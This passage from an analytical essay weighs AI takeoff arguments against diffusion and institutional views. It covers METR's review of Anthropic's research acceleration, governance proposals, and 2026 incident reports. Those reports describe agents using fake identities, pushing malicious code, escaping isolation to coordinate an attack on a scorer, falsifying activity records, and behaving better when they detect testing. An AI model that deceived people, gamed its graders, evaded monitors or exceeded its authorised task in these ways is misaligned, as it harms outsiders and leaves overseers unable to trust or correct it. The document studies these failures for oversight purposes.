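A tenfold gain would be strong evidence about step 2 of the takeoff argument, in which feedback accelerates progress. In the growth model of Cunningham and colleagues, a tenfold gain from the 16-point rise in capability they considered would be roughly enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But by October Anthropic was using stronger models, so the gain per point was probably smaller. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is weaker than evidence that the acceleration will continue, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis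 of the bottlenecks.

### Who could see the evidence

Sociologists of science routinely ask who can check a measurement and who gains from it. Anthropic let METR reach its own conclusions but could redact any information that was not already public. METR reported that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, but it means that competition between developers limits what the public can learn about its effects.

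METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. Bot Mutiny also reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

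Anthropic had reasons to want either a high or a low estimate. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might pay more for a company whose products speed up its own research. But a high estimate would strengthen calls for regulation, and a doubling of progress due to AI is a threshold in the company's own safety policy. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, though Cotra thinks it already had.

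Because the threshold was 2, small differences in a very uncertain number mattered a lot. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

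In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, almost four months later. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would have made about seven months' worth of progress in that time. The delay matters for step 3 of the takeoff argument because institutions cannot respond to an acceleration they have not heard about.

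METR's earlier reviews had been less independent or had drawn on less evidence. METR agreed with the February risk report that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey was small, for instance, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on tests and monitoring that the company had not published. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and the company could edit the text before METR approved it.

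In his study of missile guidance, MacKenzie found that people who produce a measurement are often less sure of it than people who only use it. The same seems to be happening with METR's estimate. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what caused the acceleration and METR's team was not unanimous about its size, but many headline writers simply reported that progress had doubled.

### Which research became measurable

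People also decided which kinds of research could be scored. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that most benchmarks can grade a research agent only because a person has already done the work, for example by publishing the result the agent must reproduce. Progress on these benchmarks may therefore reveal little about research where nobody knows the answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

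A company can train a model through millions of attempts at a task that a computer can grade, and this influences what AI becomes good at. AI may therefore speed up research that computers can grade long before it speeds up other research.

This could make step 4 of the takeoff argument, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions, more likely. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that making AI safe involves many vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Even without hostile intent, agents doing this work could make mistakes that neither they nor people notice, leaving a company falsely confident in its next model. Chen and colleagues chose failures with good benchmarks partly for this reason. If companies automate only the research that is easy to grade, their models could become more capable faster than anyone learns whether to trust them.

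Companies and governments could reduce this imbalance by paying for better tests of open-ended safety research. Shadow evaluations are one option, but experts need days to grade each paper, while a computer can score thousands of benchmark attempts overnight.

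## AI adoption and attempts to govern the developers

Faster research inside an AI company changes little outside it until people use the results. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base the best-known case against sudden upheaval on the delay between research and use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and explicitly reject both technological determinism and a fast takeoff.

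### From methods to changed organisations

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their account from research on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. Their account has four stages, and Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give an example, a measure and some obstacles for each.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
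| Products | A code editor with AI | Trials of how much it helps users | Unreliability, unusual cases |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan's conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) explained why a capable model may still make a poor product. An agent that gets 70 per cent of tasks right might succeed at the same tasks every time, and a company can safely hand those over. Or it might fail at any task three times in ten, which makes it almost useless for automation. Benchmarks usually give both agents the same score. His team found that over about two years, the accuracy of leading models rose sharply while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

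Users also take time to learn. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), almost a year after OpenAI first offered a reasoning model, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Organisations adapt even more slowly. Factory owners needed about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because they had to rebuild their factories and reorganise the work.

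The later stages can hold back the earlier ones. Developers of self-driving cars had to learn from failures on real roads and, for safety, expand gradually. As Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, developers of other products may also have to wait for such failures, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. *Lab vs. Life* explains that each round of AI progress would then have to wait until people had widely deployed the last one.

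This is the part of the essay that conflicts most directly with step 2 of the takeoff argument, in which feedback accelerates AI progress. If AI can improve only as fast as customers adopt it, there will be no intelligence explosion. But AI research could speed up even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right about adoption in hospitals and factories.

### Adoption by late 2026

Four years after ChatGPT appeared, American surveys fit their account of adoption fairly well. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI and that the share is rising gradually. More than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms use it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per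 cent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share had stopped growing.

These surveys use different questions, and a count of businesses gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. They still suggest that companies find it much easier to start using AI than to profit from it.

Institutions can also admit a technology in stages. In October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions in Utah without a doctor's visit, as part of a state-approved pilot. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and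 then checks a weekly sample.

Utah's officials can tighten the rules at any stage if patients come to harm, which is what social shaping theorists would hope for. However, the plan works best if the system stays much the same. If Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient, doctors could learn less about the next case from the first 500. Officials could restart the count, but if Nolla changed models every few weeks, they might never finish it.

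### The exchange with the authors of AI 2027

Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came out, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. The group's reply to the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, but that the most aggressive users set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool that predicts sepsis, but doctors can open ChatGPT whenever they like. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

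Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures are misleading. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The gap between 12 and 76 per cent is so large that the two surveys probably asked about different things. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months, apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

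The two groups also disagree about whether AI must learn slowly from the real world. The AI Futures Project observes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. Self-driving cars took decades because AI learns inefficiently from data, and researchers may be able to fix that. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will always learn this slowly, though it does not show that a fix is near.

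One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions can already be tested. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. We would expect a tie if people were close to the limit, but also if the bots were about to pass them.

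In November 2025 the AI 2027 group and Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it can do virtually everything that top human experts can, and that it would not be normal if companies built and deployed such a system within the next decade. The AI 2027 group still thought a company could build such a system in a laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought the system would need years of contact with the world.

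Both groups also agreed that rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had said their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, but they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. With this condition, the framework describes how AI will affect society if there is no takeoff, but it can no longer be used to argue that there will not be one.

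### AI as a social technology

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, thinks neither view is strange enough. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), he compares large language models to markets and bureaucracies. A market condenses what millions of people know and want into prices, and a bureaucracy condenses complicated lives into categories that officials can act on. Language models do something similar with written culture. All three process information that no individual could handle, and they change how people deal with one another.

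Farrell borrows the statistician Cosma Shalizi's idea that the singularity has already happened and was the industrial revolution. Farrell thinks it is still going on. He attributes the slow adoption of new technology partly to political struggle over who should benefit, a subject Narayanan and Kapoor discuss much less. He denies that his view is a compromise between theirs and AI 2027's, and he thinks social scientists are not yet ready to study AI properly.

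Farrell's comparison suggests that society may struggle to steer AI. People made markets and bureaucracies and can reform them, but both often produce results that nobody wanted, and nobody can simply switch them off. If AI companies answer mainly to markets, social forces could thoroughly shape their work without anyone controlling it. His account does not help us estimate how fast AI research will go, because he compares AI's effects on people and not on its own development.

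### Research inside the companies

The most important reply to Narayanan and Kapoor comes from the AI Futures Project, which argues that their points about diffusion are much weaker when applied to AI companies, because these companies face little regulation, are very good at using AI and can adopt a new model immediately.

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders. The paper cites a report by Anthropic that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's internal research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Surveys of ordinary businesses show nothing comparable.

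Narayanan responded to Anthropic's figures in a note that month. He argued that delegating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, and that even an automated process need not bring faster progress, let alone an explosion. He cited the precedent of software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies but users have seen no clear improvement in their software. In his talk, he estimated that writing code was only about a third of the job, so even if it took no time, the whole job would go 1.5 times as fast.

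The precedent is a good reason not to read too much into the 26 per cent. But METR found that Anthropic's benchmark progress had roughly doubled, which suggests that AI now helps with more than coding, that something else contributed, or both. AI research is also unusually easy to pursue without waiting for customers, because many experiments run entirely on a company's own computers.

Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore not prevent an intelligence explosion inside a few companies. It might even make one harder to handle. If few businesses depended on AI, people could switch it off with less disruption, but they would also have had less practice in defending themselves against it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, accept that attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. The same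 would be true of an AI system that acted against its makers' wishes.

### Chips, electricity, revenue and law

Defenders of the institutional view can answer that AI companies depend on a few manufacturers for chips, on utilities for electricity and on investors for patience, and that they operate under some country's law. Any of these constraints could in principle stop an intelligence explosion, but it would have to take effect before the explosion was over.

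Chips are the best test, because most growth models treat them as the main physical limit. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli models AI gradually taking over research tasks while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations, and it required AI both to take over more tasks and to run more efficiently. Almost half of his uncertainty about the outcome came from uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves. If his model is right, refusing to sell a company any more chips would still leave about an even chance of a self-sustaining acceleration.

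The stock of existing chips is also very large. Dong Jing's article on the GovAI paper, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports an estimate that one leading company's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least several million top AI researchers. This assumes that AI becomes that good without costing much more to run. If returns to research also stayed high after full automation, progress might reach ten times today's pace in about a year and a half. A shortage of computing power for experiments could make these numbers much lower.

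Residents who block a new data centre limit how many chips a company can add next year, but its existing chips will keep running unless somebody cuts the power.

Slow adoption could also leave AI companies short of money, but so far it has not. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July, even though most businesses in the Census survey did not use AI. AI companies can evidently earn a great deal from a minority of heavy users. Even if investors lost confidence, a company that had already installed its chips could probably continue its research for months on the money it had.

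The remaining option is the law, which can restrict how a company uses chips and power supplies it already has. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments can control AI as they control nuclear weapons, since AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and rivals can match the leading systems within months. This is a strong objection to trying to prevent anyone from acquiring a known capability, but a weaker one to slowing down the leaders, whose largest data centres are few, conspicuous and hard to replace. Governments would still have to know what was happening inside those data centres.

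### Control over release and use

Controlling the release and use of AI is different from controlling internal research. A government can forbid a company to sell a dangerous model but leave it free to use that model to build the next one. Steps 1 and 2 of the takeoff argument could therefore happen even under very strict rules on release.

In September 2026, OpenAI showed restraint by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned launch. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

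The decision kept OpenAI from launching a product in a highly competitive market, so safety tests can change what a company sells. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI stated that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. But a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, and a company can keep using a model that it withholds from customers.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused these limits, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September.

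The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that an appeals court majority upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, accepting the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

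This dispute is strong evidence that states can pressure AI developers, but it is also a reason not to assume that they will use that pressure to slow AI down. A company that wants to keep military customers now has less reason to insist on conditions. If Dafoe's thesis is right, we would expect a government that fears its rivals to apply this kind of pressure.

### Control over internal research

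Anthropic once promised to pause development, including its internal research, if its safety measures could not keep up with its models, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) describes a statement that cites this decision and accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. A voluntary promise can shape a company's conduct for years, but the company can withdraw it just as keeping it becomes burdensome.

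OpenAI has made the same kind of promise about self-improvement. In a post that Narayanan quotes, the company wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI did not give anyone else the power to decide when it is safe. Anthropic also accepts that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

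Outside evaluators have had more effect on what people know. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

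Comparing METR's staff to bank examiners overstates their power. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change what it does, and the bank cannot send the examiner away. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. They can tell the public, subject to redactions, that research has become dangerously fast, but they cannot stop the research.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. An order in the nonprofits' favour would apply to the companies' research as well as their products, but not to developers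 in China. Appeals could take years, and by early December the suit had not stopped any research.

### Which of GovAI's proposals are binding

Chan and colleagues want governments to start by finding out what is happening inside AI companies. Companies would have to accept embedded auditors and report how far AI has taken over their research, how fast it is improving, how they divide their research spending and whether AI makes important decisions. Governments would also develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, such as a limit on how fast capabilities can grow and the option to shut down risky experiments. They would need international agreements too, so that countries could slow down without fear of falling behind.

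| Proposal | Voluntary form in late 2026 | Binding form |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded auditors | At Anthropic and OpenAI | None known |
| Regular reports on automation and pace | Some published figures | Partial, in California |
| Safety conditions for further development | Companies' own policies | Partial, mainly for models on the market |
| Outside power to shut down experiments | None known | None known |
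| Speed limit on capability | None known | None known |
| International agreement on pace | None known | None known |

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, comes closest to legally requiring AI developers to disclose what they do internally. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. It does not require them to report how much of their research is done by AI, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but only for models they offer in Europe.

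Kapoor and Narayanan would require strong justification for some of these measures. They call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A speed limit would meet the first criterion, but it would restrict the companies that might cause an intelligence explosion, and a legislature could pass it in the ordinary way. Their criticism therefore applies much more to bans on releasing useful models than to limits on internal research.

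A speed limit would also be hard to enforce, because even METR, with access to internal data, could not determine how much Anthropic had sped up. If a law had limited companies to twice their previous speed, nobody could have said with confidence whether Anthropic had broken it.

Narayanan suggests regulating closed-loop self-improvement instead, in which AI builds its successor without people taking part. He considers this a better target than the amount of computing power a company uses, because it is where people could lose the ability to oversee research. Inspectors would not have to measure the pace of progress. But a company could comply on paper by having an employee approve whatever the system proposed, so inspectors would need to find out how often that employee understood a proposal well enough to reject it.

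## Whether AI could escape social control: the institutional argument and incident reports

Inspecting an AI company is useful only if someone can still fix the problems inspectors find. Milton Mueller, a public policy professor at Georgia Tech who has studied information technology for four decades, is confident that people can. His 2025 article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, *Artificial General Intelligence*, is the most direct statement of the institutional case against a loss of control. He argues that society shapes how far AI can go, and that computer scientists often misjudge its social and political effects.

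### Mueller's three fallacies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Mueller thinks the fear of it comes from three fallacies. He calls the first unlimited generality, the belief that a machine could have a single all-purpose intelligence and apply it to anything. The second is anthropomorphism, which credits machines with human-like goals and a wish to survive. The third is omnipotence, the assumption that a machine that calculates better than people would therefore gain power over physical resources and institutions. He had made much the same case in an Internet Governance Project white paper (2024).

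Mueller thinks AI behaves badly because people specify its goals badly. In a boat-racing game he studied, an AI system learned to circle the course because that scored more points than winning the race. He compares this to companies that obey the letter of a regulation while doing harm. Regulators can rewrite the rule, and he told Georgia Tech's news service that with AI, "computer scientists can reprogram it to fix the problem". He thinks institutions correct misaligned behaviour through this kind of feedback. If he is right, the takeoff argument fails at step 5, the claim that people cannot reverse what has gone wrong.

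The point about generality weakens the takeoff argument the least. Researchers disagree about what AGI means, but steps 1 and 2 require only that AI becomes good at AI research. A system that could do that research but not run a hospital would be enough. Doubts about what AI can do have also become outdated quickly. According to the Georgia Tech summary, from January 2026, fast calculation does not make AI capable of complex problem-solving, but by December AI had helped to resolve many of the most discussed open problems in mathematics.

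Mueller's argument against omnipotence is stronger. An AI system needs money, electricity and physical means such as robots, and a data centre cannot maintain itself. A system that suddenly turned against the people who run power stations and make chips would soon stop working. But AI companies already supply most of these things because AI earns money, and a system might obtain more by deceiving or paying people. Mueller adds that the laws of physics limit how large a machine can be and how much it can compute. These limits rule out an all-powerful machine, but people could lose control of one far below them.

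He also expects specialised institutions to do most of the regulating, with copyright law covering the data that AI companies collect and the Food and Drug Administration covering medical AI. No comparable agency oversees AI research inside a company, where a feedback loop would start.

In warning about anthropomorphism, Mueller was partly predicting what the evidence would show. He wrote that no scheming had appeared in AI products in ordinary use. An AI system schemes if it hides what it is doing from people in order to pursue aims they would reject. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 bear on Mueller's claim.

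### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, in which an AI agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI switched off some of the developers' safeguards and gave the agents access to the real internet.

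According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took action against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

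The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI then notified the people affected, helped remove what the agent had left behind, and published its report a week later. It also tightened its rules on internet access and began introducing monitoring that can block an agent while it works. This closely resembles the feedback Mueller describes, although AISI admitted that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

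AISI had made such behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, because it thought that models with safety training did not need this instruction. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

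Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

Mythos 5 had often described the maintainer as a simulated character, so the incident might have been a misunderstanding. AISI's researchers tested this by replaying the moment before the attack in a simulation. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found that after about four edits, when asked, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Yet even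 after 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which a model wrongly concludes that its plan is acceptable instead of weighing what it knows. Mueller might object that this term is anthropomorphic. Whatever the term, the gap between answers and actions makes correction harder, because a developer could train a model to give the right answer about a situation without changing what it does there.

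### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A larger incident took place at OpenAI earlier in July, while the company was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

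Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They divided the work, with one agent sending out hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

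Both incidents support part of Mueller's argument about anthropomorphism. The agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks, or to get a passing score on them, and both incidents can be explained without supposing that they hated people or wanted to survive. The boat that went round in circles had no such motives either, but it could do no harm outside its game, whereas these agents could deceive strangers and organise one another. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that dangerous behaviour does not require malevolent intentions. So people may be unable to control a machine even if it has no human motives.

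The agents also studied how to alter the records of their activity, because they wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they got their answers. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. Investigators depend on such records, and in this case they had so many to read that they left much of the work to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

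It is unclear how far people were responsible for ending the attack. It wound down after many agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and METR did not know why so many had stopped at once. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's plans to prevent a repetition. OpenAI has since said, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, that it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the stricter approach has had some effect. But The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether a developer's countermeasures address the root causes of such incidents, and each examination could take weeks or months.

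### How common such behaviour is

Neither incident strictly refutes Mueller's statement about production systems, because both happened during tests. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere. But an intelligence explosion would begin inside AI companies, where staff use unreleased models, sometimes without the usual safeguards. AISI concluded that harm may come from capable agents in internal research as well as from people who misuse public models.

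We cannot infer from these incidents how often AI systems behave like this. Mythos 5 did so in 21 per cent of its runs in AISI's test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million records of its models' activity, which found four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about one per 120 million records, and no other incidents as severe. Neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour, because AISI set a hard task with internet access and no safeguards, while Anthropic's search included a great many records in which the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar.

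It is also uncertain whether correction will work on stronger systems. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, a newer model than Mythos 5, did not attack in any of the replays that Järviniemi and colleagues analysed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this awareness partly explains Opus 5.5's improvement. If so, the model might behave worse when it thinks it isn't being tested.

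At OpenAI, the problem got worse. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published two months after the summer incidents, found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. All the attacks were simulated, and GPT-6 Astra recognised simulations so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their replays. Still, the result does not support the idea that corrections made to one generation of models will carry over to the next.

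### When feedback can correct an error

Correction by feedback works if people can see an error, undo it, and respond before it does too much damage. Regulation often meets these conditions. A company that exploits a loophole leaves behind financial records and unhappy customers, most of the harm is financial, and a legislature may be able to take a year to close the loophole without disaster.

AI does not always meet the condition of visibility. One of Anthropic's four cases dated from January 2026, but the company missed it in its first search and found it only in August, while collecting records for METR. The AI Incident Database quotes a Washington Post report that OpenAI staff took weeks to notice that a group of models had departed from a cybersecurity test in the spring. Motivated reasoning could make errors harder to see, because a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may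 accept the model's explanation of why its actions are harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident for this reason.

The errors of summer 2026 were mostly reversible. A maintainer can reject code, and a website can delete fake accounts. Repairing the model itself is harder than Mueller's remark about reprogramming suggests, because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line. Developers have to retrain it and then test whether the training worked, which is hard to establish if the model recognises tests. They also need to have kept control of the model, because a better version would not remove faulty copies running on computers they did not control.

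The condition about speed lends itself to simple arithmetic. Suppose that the harm from an error doubles every d weeks, that people need D weeks to notice it, and that they need C more weeks to correct it. The harm will have grown by a factor of

2^((D + C)/d)

before they stop it. If harm doubles every week and the whole response takes four weeks, it grows 16-fold. If AI systems then become twice as fast and the institutions stay the same, it grows 256-fold, which is the square of 16. People would have to halve their response time just to keep the harm at its old level.

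In AISI's test, the agents had three days before staff noticed, and staff then needed one hour to shut them down, so better monitoring would have helped much more than a quicker shutdown. Automatic limits can remove most of the delay, as the five-second trading pause did in the flash crash, but somebody has to foresee roughly what will go wrong and install them beforehand.

Understanding an error takes much longer than stopping it. AISI published its explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), on 23 October, 87 days after it had shut down the test. By then Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to AISI. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI, although AISI later included the model in its replays.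 If AI research went several times faster and such investigations did not, several more generations of models could appear before anyone had explained a fault in the first. This would be an example of step 3 of the takeoff argument, in which AI progresses faster than institutions can respond.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and the capacity of institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They point out that a widening gap does not prove that people have lost control, because the safeguards may have had some margin. But there is no agreed measure of either AI capability or institutional capacity, so nobody can say how much margin is left.

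### Gradual disempowerment

Mueller's argument also depends on institutions continuing to respond to what people want. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions could stop doing so without any sudden takeover, secret plan or jump in capability. Companies, governments and individuals would hand one task after another to AI because it did the work better or more cheaply. Eventually people would have little influence over the institutions that govern their lives and no practical way to regain it.

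Kulveit and colleagues observe that institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Employers need workers, who can strike or leave. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a ruler whose soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd may fall. Culture depends on people to create it and pass it on. This dependence backs up the formal means of control, such as voting and consumer choice. If AI did most of the work, people could keep all their formal rights but lose much of the bargaining power that made others respect those rights.

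Changes in one area could also reinforce changes in another. A company that earned its money with very few employees could spend some of that money lobbying for laws that favoured AI. If the government came to rely on that company for taxes, it would have less reason to listen to voters who objected. The same company might also own the systems through which those voters got their news.

States that live on oil revenue are partly comparable, because they can pay officials and soldiers without taxing most of their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such general effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Losing an economic reason to serve citizens may therefore be dangerous but not decisive, especially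 where strong institutions already exist. The comparison is only partial because even the richest oil states need people to run them, and a state that used AI for nearly everything might not.

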